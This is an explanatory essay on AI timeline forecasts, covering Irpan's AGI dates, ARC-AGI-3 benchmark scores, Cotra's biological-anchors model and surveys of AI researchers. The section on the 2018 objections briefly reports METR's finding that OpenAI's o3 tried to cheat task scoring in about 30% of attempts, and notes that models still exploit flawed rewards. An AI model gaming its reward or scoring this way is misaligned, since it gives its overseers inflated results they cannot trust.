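Irpan changed his forecast in 2020 partly because he considered the 2015 version absurdly skewed. It had put 40% of the probability into the five years before 2050 and spread the next 40% over twenty years. He had also been surprised more often than he thought a good forecaster should be. Unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data, had improved far faster than he expected. Deep reinforcement learning had improved only a little faster than he expected, and transfer from one task to another had improved more slowly.

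The progress in unsupervised learning mattered because Irpan had expected the need for people to label data to hold the field back. He had already moved his dates when people began experimenting with OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in mid-2020, but its results fitted his new view and prompted him to write the post. He also thought he had neglected improvements in research tools. Experts who judge the future by their current tools can be badly wrong. Irpan gave the example of Rémi Coulom, a leading Go programmer, who predicted that superhuman Go was about ten years away, two years before AlphaGo achieved it.

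Irpan then made himself describe how AGI could arrive soon. In his scenario, a popular product built on a large model would earn enough money to pay for larger models, while researchers converged on the few methods that improved with scale. He thought this unlikely, but by January 2024 ChatGPT had set off much the same process, and he wrote that "everything I thought was unlikely came true". He had also expected it to be very hard to give a text predictor anything like intentions. But a modest amount of further training on examples of instructions and good responses got models to follow instructions, and a model with 1.5 billion weights trained this way did better than an untuned one with 175 billion.

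In 2024, Irpan changed only the early part of his forecast, raising the chance of AGI by 2035 from 10% to 25% and leaving the median at 2045. He thought AGI would come fairly soon if scaling kept working and would take a long time if it stopped working, so good news about scaling made an early date more likely without ruling out a late one.

Reinforcement learning had little to do with this. Irpan had long told critics that training from scratch was a useful way to compare methods, and that people would eventually apply reinforcement learning to models trained by other means. By 2024 they were doing so, but colleagues told him that almost any algorithm gave acceptable results if the human preference data was good.

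OpenAI's o1, a language model trained to reason at length before it answers, made reinforcement learning important again. In December, Irpan (2024), who had by then joined an AI safety team, gave no new dates but thought o1 had opened up an inexpensive new use for computing power. He cited experiments with the board game Hex, in which 15 times as much computation during play could replace 10 times as much during training. This exchange is very favorable because training takes far more computation than playing a single game, though he suspected the rate would be several orders of magnitude worse for messy real problems. He also expected the old trouble with rewards to return, writing that reinforcement learning and search were "uniquely awful at learning the wrong goal".

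### ARC-AGI-3

Two of the 2018 objections, about how much experience an agent needs and whether its skill carries over to new environments, matter especially for AGI. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests both. Its designers describe it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It consists of games, each shown as a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and a click. It gets no instructions, so it has to discover the rules and the aim by acting. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and official scores come from games that the foundation keeps private.

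A player's score on a level depends on how many actions it needs compared with people:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

A model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. The formula caps the ratio of human to model actions at 1.15, and later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth a fifteenth of the total, so a model that finished only the easy first level of each such game, as efficiently as people, would score about 7%. In March 2026 the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, and the other three tested scored between 0.1% and 0.4%.

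Ten people tried each game, and it qualified if at least two of them completed every level. On this basis, the foundation describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, though a typical person would not necessarily solve them all.

The March scores also understated how well models could work out rules. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt the logic of five of the public games as short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the official benchmark, cleared every level and averaged 29 steps per level, compared with 47 for people. The copies were approximate, and the public games are easier than the private ones, but the result suggests that much of the difficulty came from handling the grid.

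Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 at 30.2% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% on the adapted setup. Mowshowitz quoted ARC Prize figures that gave it 70.3% on the standard setup, and he put Claude Fable 5.2 at 79% on the same setup.

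The setups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard one, it carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted one also preserves its hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported that François Chollet, who created the benchmark series, considers general-purpose settings fair if any customer can use them and nobody developed them for the test. But scores from different setups are not comparable, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised the widely shared contrast between GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% for this reason. On the standard setup alone, scores still rose eightfold, from 7.8% to 62.7%, in under two months.

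GPT-6 Astra also learned the games with less experience than people needed. At its highest reasoning effort on the adapted setup, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But a run at that effort cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 a game, while ARC Prize paid human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

### The 2018 objections in 2026

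Irpan's objection that agents master only the environment they trained in has held up least well. A single model now plays dozens of unfamiliar games, which no Atari network of 2018 could do. However, this success may reflect training on games like the private ones in ARC-AGI-3, because developers could invent large numbers of them. ARC Prize believes something like this happened with the two earlier versions of its benchmark, intentionally or not. Gemini 3, for example, used the benchmark's usual colour code in its reasoning although the prompt had not mentioned it. ARC Prize deliberately made the private ARC-AGI-3 games different from the public ones, so this explanation is less likely for the new scores, but still possible.

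In 2021 a program called EfficientZero solved the sample efficiency problem on Atari, passing the median human score on a set of 26 games after about two hours of play on each. It did so by learning a model of each game and planning with it, one of the remedies Irpan had listed.

Language models mostly avoid the problem. When GPT-6 Astra works out a new game, its weights stay fixed, and it relies on what it learned in training and on its record of play so far. Its total experience, including training, is still enormous, but developers train it once and can use it on many tasks. People depend on earlier learning too. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) recorded players thinking aloud on ARC-AGI-3 and found that both people and language models drew analogies with familiar things, although people more often explored without a definite hypothesis.

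ARC-AGI-3 is a poor test of slower learning, since its designers meant people to finish each game in about 20 minutes. It therefore can't show whether models have overcome a weakness Legg pointed to in late 2025, when they were still poor at picking up skills over weeks on a job. Success at longer commercial games doesn't fully show this either. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol completed Pokémon FireRed using only the screen image, but the internet has many guides to that game.

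Developers have avoided much of the difficulty of specifying rewards by choosing tasks whose results can be verified. In March 2026, the ARC-AGI-3 designers still saw this reliance on verifiable tasks as a limit, arguing that reasoning models can automate a field only if the underlying model knows enough about it and exact feedback is available.

Models also still exploit flawed rewards. In June 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had tried to cheat the scoring in about 30% of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks. This is probably the most important of Irpan's objections for forecasts of automated research, because an agent that learns to get impressive scores may not be doing good research.

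It is harder to judge how much results still vary with the random seed, since companies rarely publish their failed training runs. Pretraining should reduce the variation, since fewer runs will start without any successes. Irpan pointed out in 2018 that the variation might not matter much, as a company can train several versions and use the best. The company would still pay for the failed runs, so this objection is more about cost than about whether AGI is possible.

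ARC Prize does not consider a perfect score proof of AGI, because its games have fixed rules and a definite way to win. Irpan's definition of AGI also includes physical work, which games cannot test, and in 2024 he thought a shortage of robot training data would probably hold models back there. His 2015 forecast gave only a 10% chance of AGI before 2045, and he had abandoned it by 2020. That forecast now looks much too cautious, but it is too early to judge the one he made in 2024.

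## Ajeya Cotra's estimate from the brain's computing power

In the summer of 2020, while Irpan was revising his dates by gut feeling, Ajeya Cotra was trying to calculate a date from computing power. Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, which funded research on the risks of advanced AI. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated how much computation training a transformative AI (TAI) would take and when someone could afford it. The draft is over 200 pages long, according to the research group Epoch AI, and it became the standard reference for AI forecasts in the early 2020s.

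Cotra used "transformative AI" to mean AI with an effect on the world at least as large as the industrial revolution's. She pictured economic growth rising from about 3% a year to about 30%. A model might have that effect if it could do the hardest parts of science and engineering or take over a wide range of jobs.

### From the brain to a training run

Cotra began by estimating how much computation a human brain performs. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between its cells, and each passes a signal about once a second. Her central estimate was 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations (FLOP) per second, or a few operations per signal. She expected human designs to be less efficient than evolved ones, so she assumed an AI would need ten times as much, 10¹⁶ operations per second.

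She then estimated the model's size. Neural networks in 2020 typically performed 1 to 100 operations per weight for each output. Cotra thought an AI working at human speed would produce between one output every ten seconds and ten outputs a second. She settled on about 30 operations per weight per second, which gives 3 × 10¹⁴ weights, about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3 had.

The third step was the cost of training:

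training computation = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second. A subjective second is the amount of experience a person would get through in one second. P is the number of weights, and K × P^α is the number of samples training requires. Experiments with language models suggested α was about 0.8, so a model with twice the weights would need about 1.7 times as many samples. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds in each sample. Cotra called it her biggest source of uncertainty, and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible.

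### Six anchors and a median of 2052

Cotra was also unsure which biological quantity was the best guide to how much computation training would take, so she divided her probability among six hypotheses, which she called anchors. Three of them use the formula with different horizons.

| Anchor | Basis | Median training computation (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upward | 10²⁸ | 5% |
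| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, samples of seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many weights as the genome has bytes, samples of years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, samples of hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, samples of weeks to decades | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
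| None of these is enough | | | 10% |

The lifetime anchor starts with a brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a billion seconds, or 10²⁴ in all. Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000, partly because AI models already needed far more experience than people do. The evolution anchor treats the average ancestor as a tiny worm. About 10²¹ worms, each performing 10⁴ operations a second for 10¹⁶ seconds, perform 10⁴¹ operations.

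Cotra gave the lifetime anchor little weight because it implied that a rich company could already have trained a transformative model, but none had. For the same reason, she removed all the probability below 10²³ operations, roughly what DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, and some of the probability between 10²³ and 10²⁷.

In *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, David Roodman, who reviewed the report in April 2020, criticised its "ecumenical" treatment of the anchors. Bayesian reasoning combines two normal distributions for the same quantity into a narrower one, centred nearer the more precise estimate, whereas Cotra's weighted sum stays wide. Her method is correct if only one of the anchors can be true, while the Bayesian rule suits independent measurements of one quantity. The anchors look more like rival hypotheses, since the highest and lowest differ by a factor of 10¹³.

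Cotra's last step was to estimate when someone could afford to train a transformative model. She estimated that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ operations in 2020, so the medium-horizon anchor would have cost 3 × 10¹⁷ dollars, thousands of times the world's annual output. She expected the price of computation to halve about every 2.5 years, and better algorithms to halve the amount needed about as often. She also expected companies to spend more, though she did not expect their spending to keep growing quickly forever. From these trends, she reached a median of 2052 for when training becomes affordable, so a working system could come somewhat later.

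### Effective horizon length

Cotra's main assumption about reinforcement learning concerns the effective horizon, which she defined as the average amount of data a model must process before it is clear whether a small change to it made performance better or worse. In a passage quoted in AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, she adds that this horizon tends to be longer for reinforcement learning than for predicting text. A text predictor's guess can be checked against the next word, whereas an agent's reward may come late and depend partly on luck or rare situations. The effective horizon describes training, unlike METR's time horizon, which measures what a finished model can do.

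Each sample costs F × H operations, because the model has to run for the whole horizon before it learns anything from the sample. Cotra divided the possibilities into three ranges, each spanning a factor of 1,000:

- short: 1 second to 17 minutes, with a median of 32 seconds
- medium: 17 minutes to 12 days, with a median of 8.8 hours
- long: 12 days to 32 years, with a median of about a year

(The report's text starts the long range at 8.8 hours, but this must be a slip, since the stated median only fits a range that starts at 12 days.)

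Suppose, for example, that a model performs 10¹⁶ operations per subjective second and needs 10¹⁴ samples. With a one-second horizon, training takes 10¹⁶ × 1 × 10¹⁴ = 10³⁰ operations. With a one-hour horizon, it takes 3,600 times as many, or 3.6 × 10³³.

The delay depends on how fast effective compute grows, meaning the computation available for a training run multiplied by the improvement in algorithms. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra's assumptions implied growth of about 3.6 times a year, whereas Epoch AI's data imply 10.7 times. The wait for a 3,600-fold increase is

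log 3,600 ÷ log 3.6 ≈ 6.4 years, or log 3,600 ÷ log 10.7 ≈ 3.5 years.

If spending stopped growing and only Cotra's trends in prices and algorithms continued, the same increase would take about 15 years. A long horizon therefore delays TAI most if TAI is not yet achievable when the spending boom ends.

Cotra's argument for long horizons began with the sample efficiency problem that Irpan had described. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 3,000 years to read, yet GPT-3 was much less useful than a person in almost any job. Cotra thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. She doubted that researchers could write an algorithm for this directly, and thought they would probably need meta-learning, in which training finds a model that is itself a good learner. Natural selection did something like this to animals over generations lasting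 months or years, so comparing two similar models to see which learns better might take months or years of experience per sample. Cotra imagined populations of agents competing and cooperating in rich simulated worlds, in episodes lasting several subjective years each.

Evolution is a weak guide to how long a sample should be. Natural selection depended on animals living long enough to reproduce, but a developer can test after an hour how well a model has learned something and use the result as a reward. Cotra had no direct evidence for year-long horizons and described generation time as a "naive" default.

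Her own example used a much shorter horizon. She considered a model that learns unfamiliar video games as quickly as people do, and assumed a horizon of one hour. It would have about 3 × 10⁹ weights and perform 10¹¹ operations per subjective second, which puts it between a bee and a mouse. With K at 1,700, it would need about 6.5 × 10¹⁰ samples, and training would take

10¹¹ × 3,600 × 6.5 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ operations,

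or about $200 million at her 2020 prices. She was not surprised that nobody had spent that much on learning to play games.

Cotra also listed ways to shorten the horizon. People can reward behaviour they expect to bring benefits later, as parents do when they praise children for brushing their teeth. A model might learn short steps of reasoning and combine them into long arguments. Skills learned on short problems might carry over to longer ones, or the long-term part of a task might be simple enough to learn from a few examples. OpenAI Five, for instance, played Dota well with a horizon of about two minutes, because its excellent fighting made up for its mediocre long-term strategy.

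The effective horizon is an average, so a small share of long samples can dominate it. Suppose most samples last one second and the rest last 10,000 seconds. The average is about two seconds if one sample in 10,000 is long, and about 101 seconds if one in 100 is. In another of Cotra's calculations, a fraction q of the samples has the shortest horizon, the same fraction of what remains has a horizon ten times longer, and so on up to a billion seconds. The effective horizon is then 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2. Nobody knew what q was, or whether horizons would follow this pattern. Cotra found that different intuitions about how to average the horizons were an important source of disagreement about dates.

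### Cotra's later dates

Cotra's 2020 results put the chance of TAI by 2036 at roughly 15%. In August 2022, she moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040 in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022). She now put the chance of TAI at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050.

The most important reason was that she had lowered her requirements for a transformative model. In 2020 she had assumed that it would need to do almost everything that remote workers do, including scientific research. By 2022 she thought that automating most of AI research would be enough, because progress would then be much faster and the missing abilities would soon follow. For example, if people would need ten more years to build an AI scientist, AI systems doing the work ten times as fast could build one in a year.

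Cotra's lower bar for transformative AI also led her to take short horizons more seriously. Programming offers plenty of code to learn from, and a model that writes code well might speed up AI research without being a quick learner. She therefore added an anchor for language models simply scaled up to about the size of a brain, with a horizon of about one second. Her view of the horizon changed mainly because she now thought AI could transform the world without meta-learning. She had seen little evidence that meta-learning took less compute than she had expected.

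She had smaller reasons too. Her 2020 figure for operations per dollar was nearly ten times too low, a difference of about 1.8 years at her growth rate. Models had beaten forecasters' expectations on several benchmarks and had kept improving as they grew larger. She also expected profitable AI products to attract more money for research. A reader of the post objected that computing power, as well as human labour, limits AI research, so replacing the researchers might speed it up much less than Cotra expected. This objection applies to any forecast in which automated research quickly leads to all other advances.

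Cotra later moved her dates again, to a 25% chance by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2031 or 2032. These dates are for a weaker milestone than TAI, but the change is still large, since the original model gave TAI about a 5% chance by 2028 and about 10% by 2031 or 2032. In January 2026 she gave TED-AI a 5% chance by the end of that year. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her January forecasts for software engineering already seemed much too conservative.

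### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of superintelligent AI since the early 2000s, rejected the whole method in December 2021. He argued that brains and AI programs use computation so differently that knowing how much one needs is almost no help in estimating how much the other needs. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar comparison in 1988 and expected computers to match the brain by about 2010. Yudkowsky also expected new methods to make the calculation irrelevant, because the computation AGI needs depends on what researchers know, and a better idea could reduce it by more than a steady trend in algorithms would suggest.

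He was also suspicious of the date, because the science fiction writer Charles Platt had observed that forecasts tend to put AI's arrival about thirty years away. *Bio Anchors*, Scott Alexander's 2022 account of the dispute, gives examples including Vernor Vinge's 1993 forecast of 2023 and Cotra's of 2052. The coincidence is a reason to check whether forecasters adjusted their assumptions until the date looked reasonable, but it cannot show which assumption is wrong.

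Holden Karnofsky, who then helped lead Open Philanthropy, replied that much of the critique attacked assumptions about how people would build TAI that the report did not make. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, he had called the report's forecast the one he found most informative. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepted most of the specific criticisms he had heard and defended the method as a way to set limits on the date. The evolution anchor, for example, allows for a training run about 10¹⁸ times larger than AlphaStar's, and Cotra thought few experts had good grounds for confidence that even this would fail. Someone who expects TAI to take many centuries has to explain why so much computation would not be enough, or why nobody will ever have it.

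This is a good defence of a rough upper limit on the date. But Cotra also used the model's central estimates. She wrote in her 2022 post that they had been "roughly close to my all-things-considered probabilities", so it is fair to judge the median as a forecast. Yudkowsky was still raising the issue in December 2025, when he wrote in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that badly reasoned timelines had controlled Open Philanthropy's funding.

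In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla project gave Yudkowsky's side some support. It found that developers had been training language models that were too large on too little data. The same amount of computation could produce a better model if the number of training samples grew in proportion to the number of weights, instead of to the number of weights raised to the power 0.8. Cotra had based the model's size on the brain, so for her the result meant that training would need more data than she had thought. Readers discussing *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* found it odd that a more efficient way to train good models should make TAI look more distant. It does so only if TAI must have about as many weights as the brain estimate implies, which Yudkowsky rejected.

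The largest known error in Cotra's model was its estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra admitted that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends". She relied mainly on a study that found the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because image classification was a narrow task that many researchers could improve directly. Her estimate was roughly 30% a year, whereas Epoch AI's data show algorithms becoming about three times as efficient each year. Astral Codex Ten suggests that progress on AlexNet was slow because researchers had already found most of the easy improvements, while many remained for harder tasks.

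In 2023 Tom Davidson, Cotra's colleague, built a version of the model in which AI speeds up AI research, with a median of 2043. John Crox reran it in 2025 with Epoch AI's growth rates and got 2030. The new growth rates moved the date by 13 years without any change to the biology, though supporters of the anchors can say that the framework gives a plausible date with better inputs. By comparison, correcting an estimate of the brain's computation that is ten times too low multiplies the computation needed for training by about 100, because a larger model also needs more data, and this adds less than four years at Cotra's growth rate. Yudkowsky was therefore right that the brain's computing power does little to narrow down the date, and that 2052 was probably too late. The new paradigm he thought might bring AGI sooner has not appeared, and most of the gains since 2020 have come from larger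 and more efficient versions of deep learning.

Davidson's earlier report, written for Open Philanthropy in 2021, used no theory of how AI works, only the history of research effort and the fact that nobody had yet built AGI. It defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. In the simplest version, each year since 1956 counts as a failed trial, and the first year's chance of success was 1 in 300. After 64 failures, the chance of success within 16 more years is 1 − 363/379, or about 4%. Counting researchers or computing power as the trials gives higher figures, because both were growing quickly. Davidson combined the versions to get 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, and considered anything from 1% to 18% by 2036 plausible. The estimate deliberately leaves out how capable AI systems already are, so it is a starting point for a forecast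 and reveals little about what the advances since 2020 imply. Even so, its 8% is about half of what Cotra's much more detailed model gave for 2036.

### The horizon assumption in 2025 and 2026

Cotra put more weight on medium and long horizons together than on short ones. By 2025 developers were training models mostly on short samples. AI Futures Project guessed that perhaps 90% of training was predicting the next word fragment, 9% was simple coding problems and short essays, and 1% was everything else. If these are shares of the samples, and the samples last one second, ten minutes and one hour respectively, the average is about 90 seconds, which is in Cotra's short range. If they are shares of the computation, the average is about one second.

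Models trained in roughly this way can do much longer tasks. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, could complete about half of software tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours, though Cotra warned that the plausible range ran from 5 to 66 hours. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reported success on very large software projects whose results are easy to check. One would expect these results if short reasoning steps combine well and skills carry over to longer tasks, as Cotra had thought possible.

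Under the short anchor, a large enough model could become transformative through training on short samples, which would take about 10³¹ operations with 2020 algorithms. Models trained mostly on short samples have completed long tasks, which is evidence for the short anchor. Astral Codex Ten argues that the short anchor is ruled out because models can already do most tasks that take people seconds and are still not AGI, but this confuses the length of the tasks a model can do with the length of the samples it trains on.

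Pretraining probably did make long software tasks learnable with much less compute than the medium and long anchors implied. The size of the reduction is hard to estimate because companies rarely disclose how they divide training between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning has also become more important since 2024. Greenblatt thought that GPT-5 was probably not built on a much better pretrained model, which suggested that OpenAI saw more to gain from reinforcement learning. If developers have to let models work for hours before each reward, the effective horizon will rise again, especially since a pass-or-fail result carries so little information. Tests that a program can run along the way avoid some of this increase, and software has many of them.

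In 2022 Cotra said that a model trained on various video games would be evidence of the kind of efficient meta-learning she had in mind if it could then learn a new game within a few hours. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 come close, but those games take people only about 20 minutes. The results also don't show that meta-learning takes less computation than the formula implies, because her estimate for learning video games was only 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and leading developers had passed that level well before 2026.

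The remaining uncertainty about the horizon shifts the forecast by several years. GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations to train in 2020. If effective compute grows from there by a factor of 10.7 a year, it reaches the short anchor's median in about 2028, the medium one's in 2031 and the long one's in 2035. If it grows by a factor of 3.6 a year, the dates are about 2035, 2041 and 2047. Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, earlier than any of these dates, though their milestone is closer to the lower bar Cotra set in 2022 than to her original one.

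Software and much of AI research now look like short-horizon problems. There is much less evidence that this is true of work such as founding a company or running a political campaign, where results may take years and a model in a data centre cannot practise a billion times.

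## Surveys and forecasting panels, and how they scored

Cotra calculated a date from a model of how AI is trained. A simpler approach is to ask many people who know the field. Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a standing panel of experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public. Most of the researchers' dates for human-level AI are still decades away, but some shorter forecasts can now be checked, and most of those made in 2024 and 2025 underestimated how fast AI would progress.

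### Four surveys of AI researchers

Grace's team emails its surveys to people who recently published at leading AI conferences. The 2016 and 2022 surveys drew on two conferences, and the 2023 survey on five conferences and a journal. In 2023 the team offered each respondent $50 for about 15 minutes' work.

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked random groups of respondents two questions about human-level AI. One was about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other was about "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation. For both questions, the researchers told respondents to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to ignore anything for which being human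 is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Every task, 10% chance by | Every task, 50% chance by | All jobs, 10% chance by | All jobs, 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

Grace ran the survey again in December 2024. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the full title includes the phrase "sooner than we thought".

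Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. To calculate the 50% dates in the table, the team fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. These dates are often called medians, but they are not the middle respondent's answers. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgment. Averaging can also make the date unstable. If 51% of respondents were certain that an event would happen after 2100, the combined date would fall after 2100, however soon the other 49% expected it. If a few of that 51% changed their minds, the date could move by decades. This instability may partly explain why the date for all jobs moved from 2138 to 2164 and then to 2116.

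The forecast date for machines being able to do every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Experts had given similar dates before. In polls from 2012 and 2013, which used a somewhat different definition, they put even odds at around 2040 to 2050 (Müller and Bostrom, 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*).

### Who did not answer

About 85% of the people contacted in 2023 did not take part. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers unconcerned about AI's risks might not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently.

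AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that 15% is a normal or high response rate for a survey of this size, and that a similar survey of AI researchers got 4%. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end. The team also looked up some non-respondents. Researchers in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, but most such traits were not significantly related to the dates people gave. Researchers who had studied in Asia, however, replied a little less often than others and expected machines to outdo people at every task about 11 years earlier, so a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

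The low response rate is therefore unlikely to have distorted the dates much. A more serious limitation is that only 7.6% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to when such machines would arrive. Knowing how to build a neural network doesn't make someone good at predicting what the field will do over thirty years. Grace advises treating the answers as rough estimates.

### Every task or every job

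Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected full automation of labour to become feasible 77 years after high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The gap was 104 years in the 2022 survey and 69 years in the 2023 survey. Yet full automation should be feasible no later than high-level machine intelligence, because jobs are made up of tasks and a machine that could do every task could also do every job.

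Grace and colleagues do not know why, but they mention several differences between the questions:

- Respondents to the jobs question first had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to go.
- Only the tasks question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
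- Respondents may not see tasks and occupations as being as closely connected as the definitions imply.

The order of the questions seems the most plausible cause. Someone who has just tried to think of the hardest job to automate will probably have that job in mind when estimating when all jobs will be automated. The disruption clause could explain a gap this large only if researchers thought a lasting collapse of science was quite likely. The third explanation may also be partly right, because "every task" is abstract, while thinking about a surgeon brings to mind years of practical skill and responsibility.

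Respondents gave very different dates depending on how the team phrased the question. Half named the year by which an event would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening, while the others gave the chance of its happening within a fixed number of years, such as 10 or 20. In 2023, respondents who named years put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines these two results, which correspond to about 2040 and 2057. Less directly, the team also asked researchers how much of the distance to human level their own area had covered since they joined it, then projected that rate forward. The median projection reached human level in 19 years.

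The blogger Mowshowitz argues in *AI Impacts Survey* that the dates for tasks and jobs contradict each other and that readers should mostly disregard 2116, the date for jobs. He is right about the contradiction, but it doesn't show which date is wrong, since thinking about particular jobs could have made people more realistic. A better reason to prefer the earlier date is that the direct question about tasks and the projection from researchers' own areas gave similar answers, while nothing else in the survey supports 2116.

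News reports and forecasters have usually quoted the earlier date. The first report on the 2022 survey, *2022 AI expert survey results*, gave 2059 as its main result, with the caveat that leaving out the jobs question biased it. The claim "researchers expect human-level AI by 2047" omits that other researchers in the same survey put nearly the same event in the next century.

Changes between surveys are more reliable than the dates, as long as the wording stays the same. Respondents who named years gave dates about 12 years earlier in 2023 than in 2022, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Researchers clearly expected earlier dates than before, although exactly which date they expected is unknown.

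### Atari, Go and unsolved mathematics

The surveys also asked when AI could do particular tasks. A task counted as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could get a system to do it within a year if it chose to. Several tasks test the weaknesses of deep reinforcement learning that Irpan described in 2018, and others concern research.

| Milestone | When researchers gave even odds | Position in December 2026 |
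|---|---|---|
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes of play | about 2023 (2016 survey) | No clear demonstration. EfficientZero needed about two hours a game in 2021 |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players half the time, seeing only video of the screen | about 2022 (2016 survey) | No clear demonstration. AlphaStar received lists of units from the game |
| Beat the best Go players after training on no more games than they have played | about 2034 (2016 survey) | No clear demonstration |
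| Do the whole job of an AI researcher better and more cheaply | after 2047 (2023 survey) | Not yet |
| Solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without further human input | about 2054 (2024 survey) | OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one in September 2026 |

AI needed far more practice than people to learn Go. According to the survey's Go question, AlphaGo had played an estimated hundred million games against itself, while Lee Sedol had played perhaps 50,000 in his life. In 2016 researchers expected AI to take about 18 years to close that gap, but only about six or seven to meet the Atari and StarCraft milestones. Those two dates have passed, and neither milestone has clearly been met.

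The researchers may not have been too optimistic, since a task can be feasible without anyone having done it, and laboratories largely moved on from StarCraft and Atari to language models. But researchers did come to expect slower progress. When Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those from the 2016 survey, 15 had moved later and three earlier.

Their forecasts for mathematics were wrong in the other direction. The middle estimate in the December 2024 survey was that AI would not solve a famous open problem until about 2054, according to Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, as Live Science reported in *“Why would you ruin your career?”*. That was about 28 years earlier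 than the estimate, and in the same month that AI Impacts published the survey. Todd had given such a result only a 7% chance by December 2027, because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having a new idea.

Research had looked unusually hard in 2023 too. Respondents expected 33 of the 39 tasks to be feasible within ten years. The six exceptions were:

- working out the equations that govern a virtual world
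- replicating a machine learning paper
- running a machine learning study and writing it up
- proving new theorems good enough for top journals
- solving a long-standing mathematical problem
- installing the wiring in a house

Five of the six are in science or mathematics. When respondents named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated, they most often chose computing and mathematical jobs, followed by jobs in the sciences.

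Researchers also expected AI to take over their own job later than 2047, the date by which they gave machines even odds of being able to do every task. These answers are inconsistent if both refer to the same machines, which suggests that people find it hard to imagine automating work they know well. Among people who named years, the expected date for automating the job of AI researcher was about 22 years earlier in the 2023 survey than in the 2022 one, the largest change for any of the four occupations.

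Forecasters misjudged which abilities would come first. They expected AI to learn games from little practice long before it could do research mathematics. But developers got further with pretraining and verifiable rewards. These methods suited mathematics, which had plenty of text to learn from and proofs that a program could check.

### The AAAI survey

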